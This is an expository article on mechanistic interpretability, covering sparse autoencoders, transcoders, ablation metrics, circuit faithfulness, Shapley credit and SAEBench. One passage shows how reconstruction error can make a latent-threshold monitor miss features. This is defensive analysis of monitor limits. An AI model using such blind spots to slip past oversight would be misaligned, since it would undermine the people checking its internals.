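# How Much of a Neural Network's Behaviour Single Features Explain, and What Grouping Them Adds

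## Features, learned dictionaries and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its usual unit of explanation is the feature, a property of the input or intended output that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "the next word is a city". Researchers estimate features by fitting a second, simpler network to the internal activity of the first. They then remove or amplify these estimated features and measure how the output changes. Many of them are easy to name, but that does not show how much of the network's behaviour they explain, singly or together.

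### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to one another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

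Each layer has two parts. First come the attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head takes something from the stream of one token, say a name early in the sentence, and adds a transformed copy to the stream of another. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. If $x$ is one token's stream on entering a layer, then

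$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attn}(x; \text{tokens so far}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the model's prediction of the next token. An activation is any intermediate value the network computes on a particular input, such as the output of one neuron or the whole vector at one point in the network.

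Some neurons stand for a single thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that clearly detect curves. In large language models such neurons seem rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though researchers dispute how polysemantic neurons really are.

A neuron can respond to several features without any information being lost. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but rotating back recovers them. In the residual stream, no set of axes is favoured over another, since rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. "Toy Models of Superposition" therefore uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles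 out the axes, as the nonlinear function inside an MLP does. A less harmless reason for a neuron to respond to several features is that the network has more features to represent than it has dimensions.

### Two hypotheses about representation

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

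$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $w_j$ is a fixed direction and $f_j(x)$ is a number. The best-known evidence is an old result from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis only requires the step from feature values to the activation to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

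It also leaves open what should count as a feature. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition, though they admitted it is slightly circular.

The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other,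 because reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature is read as the positive part of $h$ and the second as the positive part of $-h$. These readings are exact unless both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, and then both read as absent. This method recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

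Training produces such arrangements, at least in tiny networks. The 2022 toy models had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. For full-sized language models, both ideas remain hypotheses. "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and some properties, such as days of the week, appear to lie on a circle rather than along a single direction.

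### Sparse autoencoders

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a long unknown list, and the job is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It takes an activation $h$ with $m$ numbers, turns it into a much longer code $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

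The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction; together the directions form the dictionary. Training runs the language model over a large body of text, collects activations at one place, and adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

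where $S$ penalises codes with too much activity and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Nobody labels anything. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and the leftover $h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error.

Reconstruction can fail even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the encoder takes the inner product of $h$ with each direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the inner products are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, the code is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the inner products are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$ and the code is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. If all three are present with strength 1, the directions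 cancel and $h$ is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from an empty input.

Three versions of the SAE are in common use:

- The ReLU version sets negative encoder outputs to zero and penalises the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty.
- The TopK version keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty.
- The JumpReLU version gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest untouched, and penalises the number of active latents.

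The later versions exist largely because of a flaw in the L1 penalty, which increases with the size of an active latent. If a direction of length 1 is present with strength $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent is too small by $\lambda/2$ even when its direction is exactly right. A threshold avoids this shrinkage. For example, a ReLU encoder can suppress a spurious 0.3 while keeping a genuine 2.0 by subtracting 0.5 from both, but this reduces the 2.0 to 1.5. A JumpReLU encoder with its threshold at 0.5 returns 0 and 2.0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B and found JumpReLU reconstructions at least as accurate as TopK ones at equal sparsity.

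An SAE can reconstruct its input well without explaining it. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a sparsity term, an SAE could reproduce its input while disentangling nothing. Extreme sparsity can fail too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly, yet explain nothing, by assigning a latent to every possible activation.

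### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer gets from its input to its output. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$, so the first term of its loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$.

Transcoders make connections between latents easier to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one, at the same token, is the earlier latent's value times the inner product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The inner product is the same for every input and can be computed from the weights alone. With SAEs, the path runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the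 connection varies with the input. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on a par with SAEs in sparsity and accuracy. However, Shi and colleagues report that the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

A cross-layer transcoder spreads the work over the whole depth of the model. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at Anthropic, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the latents $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to it:

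$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for a direction that persists through many layers, whereas separate dictionaries would each have to learn it again. But it can also match the model's behaviour while wrongly representing a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model.

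### Latents and features

Papers use the word "feature" in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues use it for the units of their dictionaries. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, uses "feature" for a number and "concept" for the property that the number may track. Here, a feature is a property that the network represents, and a latent is one unit of a learned dictionary, a candidate for a feature.

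Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training, so a dictionary with 30 million latents is not evidence that the model has 30 million features. Some latents never fire. An SAE with 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had only about 12 million live ones.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the directions that generated them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on them. JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a learned direction. TopK dictionaries recovered 99.9% of the true directions in the same setting. Researchers working on a real network, however, have no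 list of true directions to check a dictionary against.

### Ablation, steering and readouts

A latent may track a property that the network never uses. Even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input readable, so finding a property in the activations proves little about its role. To test for use, researchers change a latent's value partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run. For a latent with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, setting the value to $c$ means replacing the activation $h$ by

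$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\, d_i.$$

The interventions differ mainly in the choice of $c$:

- Zero ablation sets $c = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $c$ to the latent's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets $c$ to the value the latent takes on some other input.
- Steering sets $c$ to a chosen, often unusually high, value (clamping), or simply adds a fixed multiple of $d_i$ whatever $z_i$ was.

The formula starts from the original activation, so it preserves the reconstruction error. If an experimenter edits the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead, they also remove the error, and the measured effect combines both changes.

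The choice of ablation affects how much damage is measured. If a latent stays between 4.8 and 5.2 on all normal text, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never otherwise occurs, and some of the damage will come from that unusual state rather than from lost information. Mean ablation removes only the latent's variation. The same operations can be applied to whole layers, where the effect can be drastic. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one point in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. On a scale where 0% is the loss after zeroing the stream and 100% is the loss of the intact model, the SAE scored 98.2%. Zeroing the stream does so much damage, however, that almost any replacement would score well on this scale. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

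A similar choice arises at the output. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", and only two tokens have any real chance: "Paris" with a logit of 12 and "Rome" with 10. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.88. Now suppose that ablating a latent lowers the "Paris" logit to 11 and leaves the "Rome" logit at 10.

| Readout | Before | After |
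|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 12 | 11 |
| Difference between the two logits | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy (is "Paris" on top?) | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability) | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Depending on the metric, one could report that the latent accounts for a twelfth of the behaviour, half of it, or none. The logit difference usefully ignores any shift that raises or lowers both candidates' logits equally, since that leaves their relative odds unchanged. Researchers use cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimise, for whole bodies of text where no single pair of answers stands out. Some also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distribution over next tokens before and after the change.

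### What a share is worth

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations and on SAE latents for 113 tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets but worse on average. One reason, according to Peng and colleagues, is that latents are a function of the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. Peng and colleagues still recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, though a search through latents can only find concepts that the dictionary covers.

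An explanation that lists active latents also omits any part of a computation that runs through the reconstruction error. This omission can be dangerous in a monitor. In the example of the plane with three directions, two features present together each come out at half strength. A monitor that raises an alarm when either latent passes 0.6 would miss both, even though the activation still determines exactly which features are present, provided no more than two are ever on at once.

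## What it means to explain a share of behaviour

When researchers report that a set of features explains 90%, they may mean 90% of an activation's variance, of the network's loss on ordinary text, or of its score on one task. These percentages can differ widely for the same features. They also depend on whether the researchers removed the features or removed everything else.

### Share of the activation

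The usual measure of a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the squared reconstruction error by the error one would make by always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and the share of variance explained is $1 - \text{FVU}$.

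FVU treats an error of a given size the same way in every direction, whereas later layers may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another. Take the activation $(3, 4, 0.5)$ and a dictionary that misses the third coordinate, giving the reconstruction $\hat h = (3, 4, 0)$. If the average activation is zero, the variance is the squared length, $9 + 16 + 0.25 = 25.25$. The squared error is 0.25, so the dictionary explains 99% of the variance. Suppose a later layer reads the activation with weights $(1, 1, 10)$. It gets $3 + 4 + 5 = 12$ from the original and 7 from the reconstruction, so losing 1% of the squared length removes 42% of the output. The output would be unchanged with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and would fall to zero with $(0, 0, 1)$, but the FVU is the same in all three cases.

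Trained networks show the same mismatch. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs whose errors made up 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Removing the errors in the residual stream still severely disrupted the model. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a combination of a few directions tied to particular output words, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. In a task where the model had to name something from a category, swapping the first part for that of another concept put the other concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

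A direction can also have high variance but almost no effect. In a 2024 experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues took the highest-variance direction at one point in a network and replaced its values with those from other inputs. Past the first token, the direction was functionally inert. An ordinary SAE had used 593 latents for it, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's output used two.

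### Share of the loss

To measure the effect on the output, researchers insert the reconstruction into the network and let the remaining layers run. The standard score is called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, use the formula

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the intact model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after setting the activation to zero.

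This score depends on the choice of $H_0$. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. The reconstruction then scores 98%. A replacement so poor that the model predicts common words regardless of context, with a loss of 7.5, still scores 45%. If the baseline were mean ablation instead, with a loss of 7.0, the good reconstruction would score 96% and the poor one −10%. Shi and colleagues point out that some published scores use zero ablation and others use mean ablation, so they are not comparable.

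In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the training compute that a model of the same kind would need to reach the same loss. In the example, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. A loss of 2.2 then corresponds to a tenth of the original compute. This is how the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier could score 98.2% on one scale and 10% on the other. The compute figure is harder to inflate, but it is not a share of behaviour either, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute still makes most of the same predictions.

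FVU is a reasonable guide to the added loss when little else varies. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and added loss among dictionaries that differed only in size. The relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. At the same squared error, TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 increased the loss less than other types did.

### Share of a task

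Average loss covers all text at once. For a single task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that they propose as the mechanism. The components can be latents, neurons, attention heads or the connections between them. Marks and colleagues score a circuit $C$ with a metric $m$, for example the average difference between two logits:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

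This quantity is called faithfulness. Here $m(M)$ is the value for the full model, $m(C)$ is the value after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value after mean-ablating everything. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes what the model could achieve from information about the general form of the task, without any about the particular prompt.

Circuit completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, $M \setminus C$. If the circuit is complete, $F(M \setminus C)$ should be close to 0. For example, let $m(M) = 4$, $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$, $m(C) = 3$ and $m(M \setminus C) = 1$. The circuit alone preserves $2.5/3.5$, or 71%, of the behaviour. Removing it leaves $0.5/3.5$, or 14%, so the removal destroys 86%. Both 71% and 86% are defensible answers to how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

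There is also an older and stricter definition of completeness, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace to Wang and colleagues. It requires the circuit and the full model to keep giving similar outputs whichever part of the circuit one knocks out of both. A circuit of 30 components has about a billion such parts, and testing only a sample of them can give unreliable results. Later work therefore mostly removes the whole circuit at once. (The "completeness score" of an attribution graph is something else again, a share of influence that runs through features.)

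### Necessity and sufficiency

Keeping only the chosen features tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour. Removing them tests whether they are necessary. Consider two features, A and B, that together produce an output of 4, with an output of 0 when both are absent. They might combine in any of these ways:

| Combination | A alone | B alone | Both | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B |
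|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effects add | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the OR case, A explains all of the output by the first test and none of it by the second. In the AND case, the results are reversed. The two tests agree only when the effects add, which is also the only case where it makes sense to speak of *the* share that A explains.

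Researchers who remove features one at a time will overlook redundant ones, because when several features would each have produced the effect, removing any one of them changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this the problem of overdetermination. Chen and colleagues extend the point to the reverse procedure, in which researchers start from a corrupted input and restore components one at a time. This finds components that can each produce the effect alone (OR partners) but misses those that produce it only together (AND partners), because restoring only one of them has no effect.

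The best small circuit also depends on the test. Suppose a network outputs 4 if A1 and A2 are both present, plus another 4 if A3 or A4 is present. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit is A1, A2 and A3, which yields the full 8. If it is removed, A4 still produces 4. The smallest set whose removal brings the output to 0 is A1, A3 and A4, which yields only 4 on its own. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule. A minimal faithful circuit contains every member of each AND group and one member of each OR group. A minimal complete circuit, whose removal eliminates the output, contains one member of each AND group and every member of each OR group. Both contain every component that adds to the output independently. In their experiments on language models, OR groups typically linked backup paths for one function, while AND groups joined paths with different functions.

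Large gaps between the two tests occur in practice. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) examined how models that take both images and text answer questions about capitals. The experimenters counted parts of the activation as necessary if changing them made a correct answer wrong, and as sufficient if inserting them into a run on a grey image made the answer correct. In one setting, inserting components related to the country recovered about 85% of answers, but those components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples. So in roughly 70% of examples they were sufficient but not necessary, as in the OR case.

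The opposite pattern also occurs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that four language models use to tell living things from objects. The circuits sufficient to reproduce this behaviour were often large, yet ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. We would expect this if many parts must work together and a few of them are indispensable.

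Papers use different experiments to test whether a component is sufficient. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component sufficient if swapping its activations between two closely matched sentences shifts the predicted verb. The paper avoids the usual faithfulness test because it is hard to define the rest of the circuit when testing a single component. Swapping is more lenient because, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, information inserted into another run can travel onward through components outside the circuit. Ablating those components would prevent this. Steering also leaves the rest of the network running, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats it as evidence of sufficiency in a given context.

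Necessity has its own complication, since removing almost anything from a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the harm from removing a random set of components of the same number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 30% without the circuit and to 70% without the random set, necessity is $40/90$, or 44%. Ignoring the control would give 67%. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that most circuits of attention heads and MLP layers passed this test. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. These components may be necessary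 for a task only because they are necessary for nearly everything the model does.

### Dividing the credit

One could try to settle the matter with a rule that divides the output fairly among the features. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, out of a full set $N$ of $n$ features. The share of feature $i$ is

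$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In other words, one adds the features one by one in every possible order, records how much the output rises when feature $i$ is added, and takes the average. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players receive equal shares, players who contribute nothing receive nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

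For two features the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(AB) - v(B)].$$

The first bracket is what A achieves alone, and the second is how much is lost when A is removed. So the Shapley value is the average of the sufficiency and necessity test results. That is the average of 4 and 0 in the OR case, and of 0 and 4 in the AND case. A and B each get 2 in both cases, so their Shapley values don't show whether either one is enough alone or both are needed.

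*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains why this follows from the definition of the Shapley value. Any output can be written as a sum of terms for single features and terms for groups, and the Shapley value splits each group's term equally among its members. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, OR is $4a + 4b - 4ab$ and AND is $4ab$. Each feature gets its own term plus half the joint term, which is $4 - 2 = 2$ for OR and $0 + 2 = 2$ for AND.

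The equal split can also mislead readers about what happens when a feature changes. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with each input set to 1 and its average at zero. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, but setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 2, twice as much as setting $x_1$ to zero. The paper proposes crediting $x_2$ and $x_3$ jointly instead.

Another option is to report more than one number per feature. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) shows that with two players, each Shapley value is the player's unique contribution plus half of what the two share redundantly and half of what they achieve only together. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, report these parts separately. They measure how much a feature improves the prediction in every possible context,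 meaning every combination of the other features. The lowest gain is the unique part. The gain with no other features present, minus the lowest gain, is the redundant part. The highest gain minus the gain alone is the synergistic part. Applied to the output of 4, this separates what the Shapley value merges:

| Combination | Shapley values of A and B | Unique, redundant and synergistic parts of A |
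|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 2 and 2 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Both necessary (AND) | 2 and 2 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Effects add | 3 and 1 | 3, 0, 0 |

On ten attention heads in GPT-2, Aghilar and colleagues could tell redundant backup heads from pairs that work only in combination. One head had a negative unique part, so there was a context in which it made the prediction worse. The lowest and highest gains each come from a single context, so one odd combination can determine them. The number of runs also doubles with every added feature. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, and a dictionary with thousands of latents has far too many to run without sampling. Exact Shapley values have the same limit. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) can compute them directly because it divides credit among only three inputs of an attention head, the query, key and value.

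### Choices that move the number

Even with the features and the type of test fixed, the percentage depends on details of the experiment. Miller and colleagues re-examined a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original test replaced the outputs of whole components outside the circuit with their averages, and 87% of the logit difference between the two names remained. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the score rose substantially, and its median was well over 100% in the version that best matched the original description of the circuit. A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favour of the right name is larger with the circuit alone than with the full model. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so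 did ablating at every token rather than only outside the positions that the circuit specifies.

The choice of baseline can change what the task is. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore has no effect and makes the connection seem irrelevant, while setting it to zero removes the position information and makes the connection seem essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Mueller considers zero a defensible baseline for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE latents, but this does not apply to latents that are nearly always active.

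The choice of prompts matters for a similar reason. In the GPT-2 example, the circuit scored consistently higher on sentences with one order of the names than with the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a feature can be necessary on the prompts tested while another feature compensates for its loss on other prompts. Averaging also hides the effects of rare features. If removing a latent raises the loss by 1.0 on the 1% of tokens where it is active, the average loss rises by only 0.01, although the latent may be crucial for the texts in which it occurs.

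The share also depends on the readout, which is why the same ablation in the earlier "Paris" example gave a twelfth, a half or nothing. Even with a single readout, the result depends on how we average over prompts. Suppose the logit difference on two prompts is 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. Averaging first and then dividing gives $2.25/2.5$, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method produced substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit. On some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference, so a good average can hide a poor match on individual prompts.

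An experimenter using a dictionary must also decide whether to keep the reconstruction error. In the earlier example, with activation $(3, 4, 0.5)$ and weights $(1, 1, 10)$, removing the latent for the second coordinate but keeping the error lowers the output from 12 to 8, so the latent accounts for a third of it. If the error is removed too, the output falls from 12 to 3, and the latent appears to account for three quarters. Leaving the error out of both measurements gives outputs of 7 and 3, a fall of 57%. Dropping the error can show what the dictionary does on its own, but only if the comparison doesn't attribute the error's contribution to the latent. In their test suite, Karvonen and colleagues normally add the error back after an intervention, but they leave it out of one test, RAVEL, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

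### SAEBench and disagreement between metrics

SAEBench applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Several of the metrics do not measure a share of the model's behaviour at all:

| Metric | What the test does | Does the language model run with the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activation with its reconstruction | Yes |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents to change one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) and leave others alone (its language) | Yes |
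| Unlearning | Pushes latents to negative values to impair answers about dangerous biology and spare other subjects | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal | Ablates latents to rid a separate classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablates the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier suffers | No |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a known concept on a few latents | No |
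| Feature absorption | Checks how often the main latent for a concept stays silent and more specific latents stand in for it | No |
| Automated interpretability | Asks a language model to describe a latent and then predict where it is active | No |

The metrics rank dictionaries differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, led on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels but were middling at reconstruction. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs other than Matryoshka it worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. Having few active latents worked best for readability, many for accurate reconstruction, and over 400 for targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into one score because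 any weighting would be arbitrary.

Some of the disagreement comes from poor metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when the test ablated 500 latents, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as SAEs trained for longer. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a dictionary with exactly correct directions and values below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics, which are two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs led.

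Noise explains more of the variation in scores. Repeating a test on the same SAE with a different random seed typically moved the score by about 0.2% for the steadiest metrics, but by 16–39% for targeted probe perturbation when the test ablated only a few latents. Chanin also compared how the metrics ranked the same SAEs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average agreement was 0.44 for SAEs of very different design, but 0.08 for SAEs that differed in a single setting, which is the comparison developers usually need to make.

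A metric can be steady and still fail to distinguish learned features from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept its directions close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.73 on RAVEL, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. On a different causal test, which edits a few latents to control how GPT-2 chooses between two names, an SAE with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

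## What removing or amplifying one feature does

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested single latents on the GPT-2 task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Munigety looked for latents that stand for the right name and removed them one at a time. The latents came from a small, specialised dictionary of 1,024, fitted to the residual stream at layer 9 on 2,000 prompts from this task alone. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one latent that was very active when that name was the answer (30 to 52 on average) and much less active when it was the repeated name (0 to 7).

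Setting one of these latents to zero affected prompts whose answer was the latent's own name, lowering the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8. The difference hardly changed on other prompts. For a prompt with the average logit difference, the right name goes from about 43 times as likely as the wrong one to about 22 times. So the latent has a specific effect, but GPT-2 still answers correctly.

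With the fifteen most selective latents removed, GPT-2 was still right on 98.4% of prompts, and its average margin fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. However, the ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so removing all ten takes away at most one relevant latent per prompt, and none on prompts about the other six names. If the names are equally common, a loss of 0.67 per relevant latent predicts an average fall of $\tfrac{10}{16} \times 0.67 = 0.42$, close to the measured 0.39. The joint result is therefore mostly the single-latent result averaged over more prompts, which makes it weak evidence of redundancy. The single-latent result already implies that most of the margin comes from elsewhere, perhaps other latents or later attention heads that fetch the name from earlier in the sentence.

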